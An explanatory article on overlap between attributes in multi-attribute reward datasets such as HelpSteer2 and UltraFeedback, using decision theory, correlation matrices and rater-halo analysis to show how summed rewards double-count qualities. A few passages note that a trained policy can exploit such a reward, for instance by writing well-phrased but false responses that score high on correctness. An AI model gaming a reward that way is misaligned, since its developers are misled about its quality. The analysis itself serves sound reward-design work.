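# Correlated and redundant attributes in multi-attribute reward datasets

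## Attribute ratings, weighted sums and the case against overlap

A multi-attribute reward dataset is a collection of prompts and responses in which each response has a separate score for each of several named qualities, or attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Developers use the scores to train a reward model, which predicts how a new response would score on each attribute. They usually add these predictions into one number, and a language model then learns to write responses for which that number is high. But the attributes usually overlap. A response full of errors tends to get low marks for both correctness and helpfulness, and a long response may gain on several attributes at once. Adding such scores can count one quality twice and leave another with less influence than the developer intended.

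Much of the useful theory comes from decision analysts, who faced this problem decades earlier when they scored drugs, transport schemes and office buildings on lists of criteria.

### From ratings to one reward

The ratings come from people or from another language model. *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes the HelpSteer dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, for which about 200 contractors rated responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Written guidelines defined each attribute and level of the scale. The contractors rated each response on its own rather than against other responses to the same prompt, partly to limit cost, because the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses per prompt, while the number of single ratings grows only in proportion to it.

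The older and still common practice is to ask people which of two responses is better. A reward model trained on these choices gives each response one score, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers the first response (the Bradley-Terry model). *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out that when the raw data are ratings, as in the dataset UltraFeedback, converting them to choices discards the size of the difference. A pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

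They therefore fit the ratings directly. A language model without its output layer reads the prompt $x$ and the response $y$ and produces a long list of numbers, $f_\theta(x,y)$, which summarises both. A linear layer $W$ turns that list into $k$ predictions, one per attribute. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average squared gap between the predictions and the actual ratings $r$ as small as possible:

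$$\min_{\theta, W}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert W^{\top} f_\theta(x,y) - r \rVert^2$$

Each of the $k$ outputs is a reward head. ArmoRM, which Haoxiang Wang and colleagues built this way, has 19 heads fitted to ratings from eight datasets. All the heads take the same list of numbers as input, so a feature that raises one prediction can easily raise several.

Nineteen predictions do not rank two responses. For that a developer needs a single number, and the simplest way to get one is a weighted sum:

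$$R(x,y) = w_1\hat r_1 + w_2\hat r_2 + \dots + w_k\hat r_k$$

Here $\hat r_i$ is the prediction for attribute $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight.

The language model in training, called the policy, now writes responses to prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards responses with a high $R$. A simpler variant samples several responses per prompt, keeps the one with the highest $R$ and trains the policy to imitate it. In both cases the policy learns only from the total, which doesn't distinguish a point earned by correctness from one earned by verbosity, so training will push the policy towards whichever is easier to increase.

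Some methods avoid the weighted sum. For example, Zhilin Wang and colleagues trained a language model to write responses that match a requested set of attribute scores. But a developer who wants a single reward has to decide what goes into the sum, and the first evidence available is usually a table of correlations.

### Correlation in plain words

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores move together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no tendency either way) to +1 (perfect agreement).

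Pearson's coefficient measures closeness to a straight line. For each response, take the distance of each score from its own average, multiply the two distances, average these products over all responses, and divide by the two standard deviations:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(a-\bar a)(b-\bar b)]}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_b}$$

Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's coefficient calculated on ranks, where the lowest score becomes 1, the next lowest 2, and so on. Suppose four responses get 1, 2, 3 and 4 from one reward head and 1, 2, 3 and 10 from another. The order is identical, so Spearman's coefficient is 1. Pearson's is about 0.89 because the last point lies well off the line through the other three.

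In *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, Marttunen, Haag and colleagues use Pearson's coefficient for continuous scales and suggest a rank correlation where the values are ordinal or the relation may be curved. Strictly speaking, ratings from 0 to 4 are ordinal, since nobody has shown that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. Spearman's coefficient, a rank correlation, is therefore safer for them, though published tables often give Pearson's.

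Both coefficients describe a particular set of responses. If a developer collects new responses from a different model, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness can change even if their definitions stay the same.

### What utility theory requires of a set of attributes

Multi-attribute utility theory deals with choices between options that a person values for several reasons. Its standard requirements for a list of attributes go back to Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. A textbook chapter, *Decisions involving multiple objectives*, restates them with the example of a print shop looking for a new office.

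The list of attributes should be complete, covering everything the owner cares about. It should be operational, meaning that someone can score each office on each attribute. It should be decomposable, meaning that the owner can judge an office on one attribute without thinking about the others. If he cannot say how comfortable an office is until he knows its size, he needs to redraw the list. No attribute should duplicate another, because duplication gives some objectives too much weight. The list should also be as short as the decision allows.

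These requirements conflict. "Helpfulness" is vague, and a developer who wants it to be operational will break it into parts that raters can judge. Zhilin Wang and colleagues did this by proposing that helpfulness consists of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but they also kept overall helpfulness as a fifth rating. Keeping it is sensible for studying what drives helpfulness, but risky if the ratings are summed. A decision analyst would arrange the attributes in a tree, with helpfulness above the other four, and score only the lowest level, because adding helpfulness to its own parts counts those parts twice.

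Keeney and Gregory (2005) argue in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* that each attribute should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. Attributes in reward datasets are most likely to fall short on directness. An attribute is direct if it describes what people want rather than a proxy for it. Verbosity may not be direct, because people may prefer longer responses for the relevant information they tend to contain, in which case length is only a proxy for that information.

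A weighted sum also requires mutual preferential independence, which roughly means that the trade-off a person accepts between any two attributes does not depend on the levels of the others. For example, a developer who would give up one point of coherence for one point of correctness in a short response must accept the same exchange in a long one. For three or more attributes that all matter, this condition and some technical ones about continuity guarantee that an additive formula can reproduce the person's ranking.

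Adding up separately collected ratings does not necessarily give that formula. In *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (Dyer and Smith, 2022), Smith asks whether mutual preferential independence is enough for additivity. Dyer agrees that it is, but adds that anyone who defines the score for each attribute separately, with no explicit trade-offs against another attribute, is implicitly assuming that the scores measure strength of preference. The same applies to reward datasets. The HelpSteer contractors never said how much correctness they would exchange for how much coherence. Summing their ratings assumes that people value a step from 1 to 2 on correctness as much as a step from 3 to 4, which the rating task did not check.

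Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward over many sampled responses, so a weighted sum must also rank policies correctly. For example, two policies might be scored on usefulness and safety. Half of the first policy's responses score 4 on both attributes, and half score 0 on both. Half of the second policy's responses are useful but dangerous (4 and 0), and half are safe but useless (0 and 4). The average sum is 4 for both policies. If a developer prefers one policy to the other, no weighted sum of the two scores can express that preference, because the average of a weighted sum depends only on each score's own distribution, not on which scores occur together.

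### Correlation, redundancy and dependence

Two attributes may have scores that correlate in the data, they may express the same value, or the worth of one may depend on the level of the other. People often treat one of these claims as if it implied another, although each can hold without the others.

A correlation between two attributes does not show that one is redundant. Safer cars tend to cost more, so price and safety correlate across the cars on sale, but no buyer would drop price as a criterion for that reason. Marttunen and colleagues give three possible explanations for a strong positive correlation between objectives, with examples from water management. The objectives may overlap, as a lake's ecological quality overlaps with its water quality, in which case merging them makes sense. One may be a means to the other, as a lower phosphorus load is a means to less eutrophication (the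 overgrowth of algae). Or the two may share a cause, as when neglected sewer pipes both break and contaminate the groundwater. Broken pipes and contaminated groundwater are still separate harms, so dropping either from the analysis would leave out something that matters.

Calling two attributes redundant is a claim about values. Trials of arthritis drugs report how many patients improved by at least 20% and how many improved by at least 50%. Every patient in the second group also belongs to the first, so adding the two figures counts patients with the larger improvement twice. This overlap follows from the definitions, so we can establish it without computing a correlation coefficient.

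Most cases are less clear, and a British government manual, *Multi-criteria analysis*, offers a test for them. In its example, a drug company scores compounds on commercial value and on unmet medical need. These scores correlate because a widespread and serious disease makes for a large market. If two compounds have the same cost, expected return and other scores, but the company prefers the one that meets a greater medical need, then it values meeting that need for reasons beyond the money, perhaps its mission or its reputation among scientists. Using both criteria is then not double counting, even though the scores correlate. For a company that cares only about the return, the same two criteria might well be redundant. The manual concludes that nobody can judge double counting objectively, because it depends on what the organisation values.

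The test also applies to reward data. For two responses with equal scores on every attribute except helpfulness, the test is whether the developer has a reason to prefer the more helpful one. If correctness is defined narrowly, the developer clearly does, because a response can be free of errors and still leave out half of what the user asked for. Such a reason is harder to find under HelpSteer's guidelines, which define correctness to include covering everything the instruction required.

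Preferential dependence is a different problem. The manual's example is a trifle, whose appeal depends on the proportions of jelly, custard and sponge rather than on the amount of each. In health policy the usual example is disease severity and health gain, because the value of a given improvement may depend on how ill the patient was. Marsh, Thokala and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating MCDA into HTA*, found this potential fault in three of the four priority-setting exercises they examined. They treat non-overlap and preferential independence as separate conditions for an additive model, and where preferential independence fails they suggest either a non-additive formula or a new set of criteria. Keeney (1981), in *Analysis of Preference Dependencies Among Objectives*, had recommended changing the criteria, by finding out why the preferences depend on each other and then splitting or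 transforming the attributes to reduce the dependence.

In a reward, detail and correctness are the attributes most likely to interact. More detail improves a response when it is true and harms it when it is false. This holds even in a dataset where verbosity and correctness have zero correlation, so the interaction can't be detected from a correlation table.

The British manual suggests that a check for preferential independence will also expose double counting, because someone scoring an option on a duplicate criterion will want to look back at the original score. That may happen in a workshop where people discuss the criteria, but the check seems a weak safeguard for ratings, because a contractor can judge the same quality twice under two names without noticing.

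### How a duplicate score reverses a ranking

Suppose a developer cares equally about usefulness and safety and gives each a weight of 1. Response A is useful but risky, and response B is less useful but much safer. The developer then replaces usefulness with two attributes, say "helpful" and "addresses the request", and raters always give the two attributes the same score.

| Response | Usefulness | Safety | Sum | Sum with usefulness entered twice |
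|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

B wins by 6 to 5 under the original sum, but A wins by 9 to 8 once the duplicate is added. The responses are the same, but usefulness now has twice the weight of safety. The developer still believes the two count equally, because every weight in the formula is 1. A policy trained on this reward would learn to produce more responses like A.

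The combined weight of the two copies causes the damage. If each had a weight of one half, the totals would return to 5 and 6 and B would win again. Moving weight from one copy to the other changes nothing. Similarly, Marttunen and colleagues observe that, in general, how a planner divides weight among positively correlated objectives hardly affects the outcome. The outcome depends on the group's total weight relative to the weight of everything outside it.

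The example also shows how a common test for redundancy can fail. The textbook chapter advises deleting an attribute and leaving it out if the best choice stays the same. Deleting one copy of usefulness here changes the winner from A to B, so the test wrongly suggests that the duplicate is needed. The test works only if the developer first decides how much usefulness should count in total and restores that total after each deletion.

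Published scoring models also contain overlapping criteria. The review *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs* describes a model for rare-disease drugs with separate criteria for clinical effectiveness, health benefits and cost-effectiveness, all of which include how well the drug works. Asking people to choose the weights by hand does not reliably correct for overlap. In the experiments on "splitting bias" that Marttunen and colleagues cite, dividing an objective into parts could raise the total weight people gave it, even though the parts contained no new information.

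## Measuring overlap in HelpSteer and UltraFeedback

Helpfulness and correctness are nearly duplicates in HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer, though no two attributes in the published datasets are exact duplicates. Their correlation is 0.94 in HelpSteer2, up from 0.85 in HelpSteer. The definitions of the two attributes barely changed, so most of the rise probably comes from which responses people rated and how they rated them.

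### How NVIDIA collected the two HelpSteer datasets

For HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues gathered 10,459 prompts. The data company Scale AI wrote about half, and the rest came from templates. Many prompts included a text to summarize or otherwise work on, so the average prompt was about 2,500 characters long and the average response only 500. A single in-house model with 43 billion parameters wrote four responses to each prompt. After quality checks, 37,120 responses remained, each with ratings from one annotator.

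Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, changed almost every part of this. Over 95% of their prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. They left out prompts containing code because their annotators weren't qualified to judge it. Each prompt got two responses from different sources. These sources included several generations of NVIDIA models, the open model Mixtral and human writers, who wrote about 6% of the responses.

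At least three annotators scored each response on all five attributes, rating the two responses to a prompt one after the other. If the annotators' helpfulness scores for a response differed by more than two points, two more annotators rated it. The team kept the three sets of ratings that agreed best, then dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which annotators still differed by more than two points on helpfulness. In total, the team removed about half of all annotations, leaving 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts.

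The HelpSteer2 guidelines define the attributes in a way that makes some overlap likely. They describe helpfulness as an overall quality rating, and correctness still includes completeness, so a response with the top correctness score will rarely be unhelpful. Verbosity is relative to the prompt. Two responses of equal length can get different verbosity scores if one prompt calls for a single word and the other for an essay, so verbosity and length need separate correlations.

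HelpSteer3, which NVIDIA released in 2025, replaced the five ratings with written feedback and overall preferences between responses. It therefore has no attribute correlations to compare with the earlier ones.

### Why the correlations with helpfulness changed

The correlations and standard deviations in this table come from Wang and colleagues. The last two columns follow from them by arithmetic.

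| | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 | Standard deviation, HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 | Slope, HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.27 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 | 427 | 1,066 | 0.45 per 1,000 | 0.10 per 1,000 |

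The slope is the average difference in helpfulness between responses that are one point apart on the attribute. It equals the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of helpfulness (0.98 in HelpSteer, 1.27 in HelpSteer2) and divided by the attribute's standard deviation.

Coherence shows why the slope is worth calculating. Its correlation with helpfulness fell from 0.63 in HelpSteer to 0.50 in HelpSteer2, and Wang and colleagues call it a much weaker predictor in the newer data. They attribute this to stronger models, whose responses were nearly all coherent, with the mean score rising from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 4. But the slope rose from 0.81 to 0.97 points of helpfulness per point of coherence. Coherence seems to matter as much as before, but it can account for less of the variation in helpfulness because most coherence scores are near the maximum.

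Statisticians call this effect range restriction. If the straight-line relation between two scores and the scatter around it stay the same, and the standard deviation of the predictor changes by a factor $u$, the correlation changes from $\rho$ to

$$\rho' = \frac{u\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+u^2\rho^2}}$$

For coherence, $u$ is 0.65/0.77, or about 0.84, which lowers the correlation from 0.63 to 0.57, about half of the observed fall. Most of the rest reflects the wider spread of helpfulness, much of which was unrelated to coherence.

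For correctness, the same formula predicts that the change in spread alone would raise the correlation from 0.85 to 0.90. The spread grew by a factor of 1.28, perhaps because the responses now came from models of very different strength. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the correlation rose because factual accuracy matters more once every response is coherent. That may explain some of the remaining increase, but the extra annotators may also have contributed. Random error in ratings lowers correlations, and averaging three ratings removes some of that error. So does discarding the samples on which annotators disagreed most (agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79 over the project).

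Wang and colleagues conclude that complexity and verbosity both influenced the annotators less than before. The slopes support this only for verbosity. Complexity's slope rose slightly, so its lower correlation is again due to spread. Verbosity's slope fell by more than half, and its correlation fell to 0.06, whereas range restriction alone would have lowered it only to 0.21. The change for length is even larger, because lengths varied much more in HelpSteer2, which should have raised the correlation.

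One plausible reason is that extra length helps only until a response is complete. The average response grew from about 500 characters to about 1,500, and an extra paragraph is more likely to supply something missing from a short answer than from a long one. But the prompts also changed, so comparing these two datasets can't show whether this explanation is correct.

### UltraFeedback's four aspects

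Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, used a language model as the annotator. They collected 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, respond to each. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker open models. To vary the responses further, they added a short principle to each model's prompt, such as one encouraging honesty.

GPT-4 then scored the 255,864 responses on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Truthfulness is whether the content fits the facts and the prompt, and honesty is whether the response expresses uncertainty where the model lacks knowledge. GPT-4 used a separate guide for each aspect, which described every score from 1 to 5. It scored all four responses to an instruction together and wrote a rationale for each score. Cui and colleagues averaged the four scores into one reward.

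UltraFeedback also tested a single overall score from GPT-4 in place of the average of its aspect scores. Across four datasets of human preferences, the reward model trained on averages picked the preferred response 71.0% of the time, against 69.9% for the one trained on overall scores. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of splitting quality into aspects, because GPT-4 gave the overall scores one response at a time, unlike the aspect scores.

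There seems to be no published correlation matrix for the four aspects. Developers can calculate one from the public ratings, but the published evidence is indirect. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) describes a reward model that infers from a few example choices whether a user is judging by honesty, helpfulness or truthfulness. With ten examples, the model matched models trained separately for each aspect, but it distinguished honesty from truthfulness less clearly. The paper suggests this is because the two are close in meaning, so choices based on them correlate.

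An example in Cui and colleagues' paper suggests another overlap, between instruction following and helpfulness. A user asks for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D. GPT-4 scores four responses on instruction following alone, and it marks two of them down for lacking detail about factors that may affect the timing, though the user hadn't asked about those factors. The two longest responses both get 5. At least in this example, the instruction-following score partly rewards thoroughness, which one would expect to count towards helpfulness instead.

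*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) selected pairs of responses from UltraFeedback to produce correlations of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 between truthfulness and instruction following. These values are experimental settings, not estimates for the dataset as a whole.

### Choosing a coefficient

Most ratings in these datasets are whole numbers on a five-point scale, and many are tied at the top, so Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients can differ considerably. Suppose nine responses score 4 on coherence, with helpfulness scores of 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4. A tenth is gibberish and scores 0 on both. Pearson's coefficient is 0.76 and Spearman's is 0.54, because Pearson's gives full weight to how far the bad response lies from the others. If the developer filters that response out, coherence no longer varies and neither coefficient is defined.

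The choice between Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients should depend on the purpose. The variance of a weighted sum of scores depends on their covariances, so Pearson's coefficient predicts how the sum will behave. Spearman's coefficient suits comparisons of order, and *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) uses it for its ordinal ratings. Both are easy to calculate, and a large gap between them usually means that a few extreme responses or a curved relation should be examined.

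Significance tests are of little use here. In the device-repair data, which has 11,892 responses, even a correlation of 0.10 between correctness and safety is significant at $p<0.0001$.

### Pooled responses or differences within a prompt

A correlation over all responses mixes two things. Some prompts are easy, so every response to them scores well on everything, and some responses are better than others to the same prompt. For attributes $a$ and $b$ and prompt $x$, the covariance splits accordingly:

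$$\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)=\mathrm{Cov}(\bar a_x,\bar b_x)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(a,b\mid x)\big]$$

The first term compares the average scores of different prompts. The second compares responses to the same prompt. The two can have opposite signs, as in this example with an easy prompt and a hard one:

| Prompt | Response | Correctness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Easy | 2 | 3 | 4 |
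| Hard | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hard | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Across all four responses, the correlation between correctness and coherence is 0.8. Within each prompt, however, the more correct response is the less coherent one, so the correlation between the differences is −1. A policy that learns by comparing responses to the same prompt gains nothing from the prompt being easy, so the attributes conflict for that kind of training. A developer who looked only at the overall correlation might well merge them and hide the conflict.

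Subtracting each prompt's average score on each attribute from its responses' scores, then correlating the remainders, gives the within-prompt correlation. The HelpSteer correlations appear to be pooled across prompts, since the same table gives a correlation between helpfulness and prompt length, which can't vary within a prompt. Pooled correlations still help explain what a reward model learns when it fits ratings directly, because that training uses the differences between prompts.

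Measured overlap also depends on which models wrote the responses. Cui and colleagues report that the GPT models had the best average scores on all four UltraFeedback aspects and that larger models generally beat smaller ones. When one strong and three weak models answer a prompt, the four aspect scores will therefore tend to rise and fall together. During reinforcement learning, every response comes from the same policy, so the correlation may be much lower. A developer with the resources should measure overlap on several samples per prompt from the policy itself.

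Pairwise data also allow a more concrete description of overlap. If the differences on two attributes follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the attributes favour different responses in a share of pairs equal to

$$\frac12-\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* derives the share of pairs in which two attributes favour different responses, to show why correlated attributes are hard to weight. The share is 50% at a correlation of 0, 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. When both attributes favour the same response, any positive weights predict the same choice, so only the other pairs show how people trade one attribute against the other. At 0.9, six pairs in seven carry no information about the trade-off. UltraFeedback has enough pairs in which truthfulness and instruction following favour different responses to fill a test set of 15,000.

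### The whole matrix and its eigenvalues

Correlations with helpfulness say little about how the other attributes relate to each other. If $a$ has known correlations with $b$ and $c$, the correlation between $b$ and $c$ can lie anywhere in the range

$$\rho_{ab}\,\rho_{ac}\;\pm\;\sqrt{(1-\rho_{ab}^2)(1-\rho_{ac}^2)}$$

because any value outside it would give some weighted sum a negative variance. For correctness and coherence in HelpSteer2 the range runs from 0.18 to 0.76. For complexity and verbosity it runs from −0.97 to 0.99, which rules out almost nothing.

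HelpSteer allows a better estimate because Wang and colleagues also report a regression. Correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone has a correlation of 0.8525 with helpfulness, so it explains $0.8525^2$, or 72.7%, of the variance. The other three attributes together add about 0.3 percentage points, although coherence alone has a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness. Wang and colleagues find that each attribute's contribution is statistically significant, but with 37,000 responses even a tiny contribution can be.

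Coherence adds so little because it overlaps heavily with correctness. The regression implies that their correlation is between about 0.69 and 0.79. A table that lists only correlations with helpfulness does not show this overlap.

The device-repair data show the opposite pattern and come with a full matrix of Spearman correlations:

| | Correctness | Completeness | Practicality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
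| Correctness | 1 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Completeness | 0.17 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Practicality | 0.11 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Safety | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 1 |

Practicality is fairly closely related to both completeness and safety, but correctness hardly overlaps with the other ratings.

Each eigenvalue of this correlation matrix is the variance of a particular combination of the standardised scores, and the eigenvalues add up to the number of attributes. If the four attributes were uncorrelated, every eigenvalue would be 1. An exact duplicate would produce an eigenvalue of 0, because the difference between the two copies never varies. The eigenvalues here are 2.04, 0.97, 0.72 and 0.27. The first combination is mostly practicality, safety and completeness, and accounts for half of the total variance. The second is almost entirely correctness. For helpfulness and correctness alone in HelpSteer2,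 the eigenvalues are 1.94 and 0.06, so the difference between the two scores accounts for only 3% of their total variance.

Small eigenvalues can also reveal redundancy that no single correlation does. Suppose a dataset has four uncorrelated attributes with equal variance, and a fifth that is their sum. The sum has a correlation of only 0.5 with each of the four, but the eigenvalues are 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the zero means that one of the five scores can be calculated exactly from the rest. A dataset that rates overall helpfulness alongside its supposed components may have similar redundancy.

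The variance inflation factor shows which attributes are most predictable from the others. It equals $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of an attribute's variance explained by a regression on all the other attributes. The factor is 1 when the others explain none of the variance and grows without limit as $R^2$ approaches 1. Helpfulness has a factor of 3.7 in HelpSteer and at least 9 in HelpSteer2, where correctness alone explains 89% of its variance. The common warning levels of 5 and 10 come from concerns about unstable regression coefficients and have no special meaning for a reward.

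### Separate figures by task type

A correlation near zero can be an average of strong relations in opposite directions. In the HelpSteer2 guidelines, the more verbose response is rated less helpful on one prompt and more helpful on another. The first prompt asks whether a paragraph about a song includes any religious comments, yes or no. The response "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity, while a full sentence with the same content gets 3 and 2. The second prompt asks for ways to prevent and treat eczema. A list of about twenty suggestions gets 3 for helpfulness and 4 for verbosity, while a short response that recommends spiritual guidance gets 1 and 1.

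The less verbose response is more helpful for the first prompt but less helpful for the second. Across all four responses, the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness is −0.04. Four training examples for annotators are not evidence about the dataset, but the correlation of 0.06 across HelpSteer2 could also be the result of opposite relationships cancelling out. If so, a fixed weight on verbosity would be wrong for both kinds of prompt.

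So a developer should calculate the correlation matrix separately for task types such as factual questions, summaries, creative writing and code, and check how many responses each matrix is based on. Pooled figures also don't show how attributes correlate on tasks the dataset leaves out. HelpSteer2 has no coding prompts, and the low correlations for correctness in the device-repair data suggest that correctness and helpfulness aren't nearly identical in every domain or under every set of definitions.

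### Human labels or reward-model predictions

The policy learns from the reward heads, whose outputs may overlap more than the annotators' ratings did, partly because random error lowers the correlation between ratings. If two qualities have a true correlation of 0.8 and independent error makes up 40% of the variance in each rating, the ratings will have a correlation of only 0.48. Training a reward model on many such ratings averages out most of the error, so the correlation between its predictions can rise back to 0.8. It can also exceed 0.8 because the heads share the same internal features. Most of ArmoRM's heads, for instance, give higher scores to more verbose responses.

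*PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu et al., 2025) offers suggestive evidence of overlap. It used a reward model that predicts the five HelpSteer2 attributes to score pairs of responses from which people had chosen the one better suited to a particular user. On questions written for specific users, the chosen response received the higher helpfulness score in 70% of pairs. The figures for the other four attributes were between 68% and 70%. Verbosity had exactly the same figure as helpfulness, although the two attributes are almost unrelated in the HelpSteer2 ratings.

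This doesn't prove that the heads had merged. Two heads that are each right about 70% of pairs could agree on anywhere from 40% to 100% of them. The responses also differed from those in HelpSteer2, and personalised answers may be both longer and better. Correlating the heads' scores on these pairs would show how much the heads overlap.

When a language model supplies the ratings, the choice of model also affects the measured overlap. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) measures overlap among six criteria for rating surgeons' comments to trainees. With GPT-4o as the scorer, the average absolute correlation between criteria was 0.26. The largest variance inflation factor was 2.25 with GPT-4o, 3.29 with Mistral and 3.95 with Qwen. The other five criteria therefore explained about 56% of the variance in the most predictable criterion under GPT-4o,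 but about 75% under Qwen. The definitions were the same throughout, so at least some of the overlap came from the scorer.

A developer should therefore calculate the matrix twice on the same held-out responses, once from the labels and once from the predictions. If the attributes overlap more in the predictions than in the labels, the developer should average several independent ratings per response and recalculate the labels' matrix. If the gap closes, rating error had lowered the measured overlap in the labels. If it persists, the reward model is probably adding overlap.

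## Telling real overlap from rater halo

Two attributes can correlate because responses that are good in one way tend to be good in the other, or because a rater who likes a response gives it high marks for everything. Psychologists use the word "halo" for an overall impression that influences separate scores. Edward Thorndike introduced the term in 1920, after noticing that army officers' ratings of their men on qualities such as physique, intelligence and character were too closely correlated to be believable. *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) distinguishes "true halo", which comes from real overlap between the criteria, from "illusory halo", which comes from the rater's bias. Most people use "halo" to mean only the bias.

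Real overlap and rater halo can produce the same correlation table, but they need different remedies. If the overlap is real, the ratings are sound and the developer only has to change how the reward combines them, whereas halo makes the ratings themselves wrong. Suppose annotators give well-written responses high marks for correctness without checking the facts. A reward head trained on those marks will partly predict writing quality, and a policy can then earn a high correctness score with a well-written but false response. Merging correctness with coherence would only hide this problem, so the developer needs to collect new correctness ratings.

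### Comparing raters as well as attributes

In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a test that separates real overlap from rater halo. A researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and correlates every pair of measurements. In rating data, each annotator can serve as a method. The invented figures below show how two attributes might correlate under each cause.

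| Correlation between | Real overlap | Halo |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators' scores for the same attribute | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One annotator's scores for the two attributes | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| One annotator's score for one attribute and another annotator's score for the other | 0.40 | 0.10 |

If the overlap is real, the correlation is the same whether the two scores come from one annotator or two. If it comes from halo, most of the correlation disappears when the scores come from different annotators, because one annotator's impression can't affect another's marks. A developer who only compared scores given by the same annotator would see a correlation of 0.40 in both cases.

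The test cannot detect a bias that all annotators share. If confident prose sways them all in the same way, the correlation between different annotators will be high too, and the bias will look like real overlap.

### A reliability check on HelpSteer2

Wang and colleagues report how well annotators agreed on each attribute, but not how one annotator's scores for one attribute correlate with another annotator's scores for a different attribute. The agreement figures are enough for a rough check. The calculation below is not in their paper and uses only its published figures.

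The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variance that reflects something raters agree on, as opposed to random error. If two single annotators agree at a level $r$, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of $n$ annotators:

$$R_n=\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Agreement was 0.791 for helpfulness and 0.793 for correctness, so the mean of three annotators has a reliability of about 0.92 for each. If the errors in two attributes are independent, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities corrects for them:

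$$\rho_{ab}=\frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{R_a R_b}}$$

| Attribute | Agreement between two annotators | Reliability of the mean of three | Correlation with helpfulness | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.793 | 0.92 | 0.943 | 1.03 |
| Coherence | 0.428 | 0.69 | 0.498 | 0.62 |
| Complexity | 0.427 | 0.69 | 0.181 | 0.23 |
| Verbosity | 0.548 | 0.78 | 0.060 | 0.07 |

The figure for correctness is impossible, since no correlation can exceed 1. If the inputs are right, the errors must be correlated, so that annotators who score a response too high on helpfulness also tend to score it too high on correctness. Halo would produce this pattern, but so would differences in strictness, because a harsh annotator marks down both attributes on every response.

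The size of the effect matters more than its existence. When both attributes have reliability $R$ and their errors have correlation $e$, the observed correlation is

$$r_{ab}=R\,\rho_{ab}+(1-R)\,e$$

With $R=0.92$, errors make up only 8% of the variance. If the true correlation is 1, the errors must have a correlation of about 0.29 to produce the observed 0.943. Even if the errors are identical, the true correlation is about 0.94. So halo that differs from one annotator to the next can't explain why helpfulness and correctness are nearly duplicates in this dataset. The annotators as a group judged them nearly the same. The overlapping definitions in the guidelines are a likely reason, but a bias common to all the annotators would have the same effect.

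The excess over 1 is small, and the inputs are rough. An agreement of 0.85 instead of 0.79 would bring the corrected figure down to 1. The agreement figures are quadratic-weighted kappas, a statistic that penalises large disagreements more than small ones and only approximates reliability. Filtering also raised them, from 0.706 to 0.791 for helpfulness in the last step alone. Fresh annotators would probably agree less, which would push the corrected figure further above 1. But filtering also breaks the Spearman-Brown formula's assumption that different annotators' errors are independent. The lower limit of about 0.94 for the true correlation, by contrast, hardly changes if agreement is anywhere from 0.70 to 0.85.

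Coherence has the opposite problem, since random error must be hiding some of its overlap with helpfulness. The observed correlation is only 0.50, but annotators agreed poorly on coherence, and correcting for that raises the figure to about 0.62. If the errors in coherence and helpfulness also have a correlation of 0.29, the corrected figure falls to 0.57. Noise lowers the observed correlation and halo raises it, so a moderate value can conceal a good deal of both. Correcting for noise barely changes verbosity's near-zero correlation, so noise doesn't explain it.

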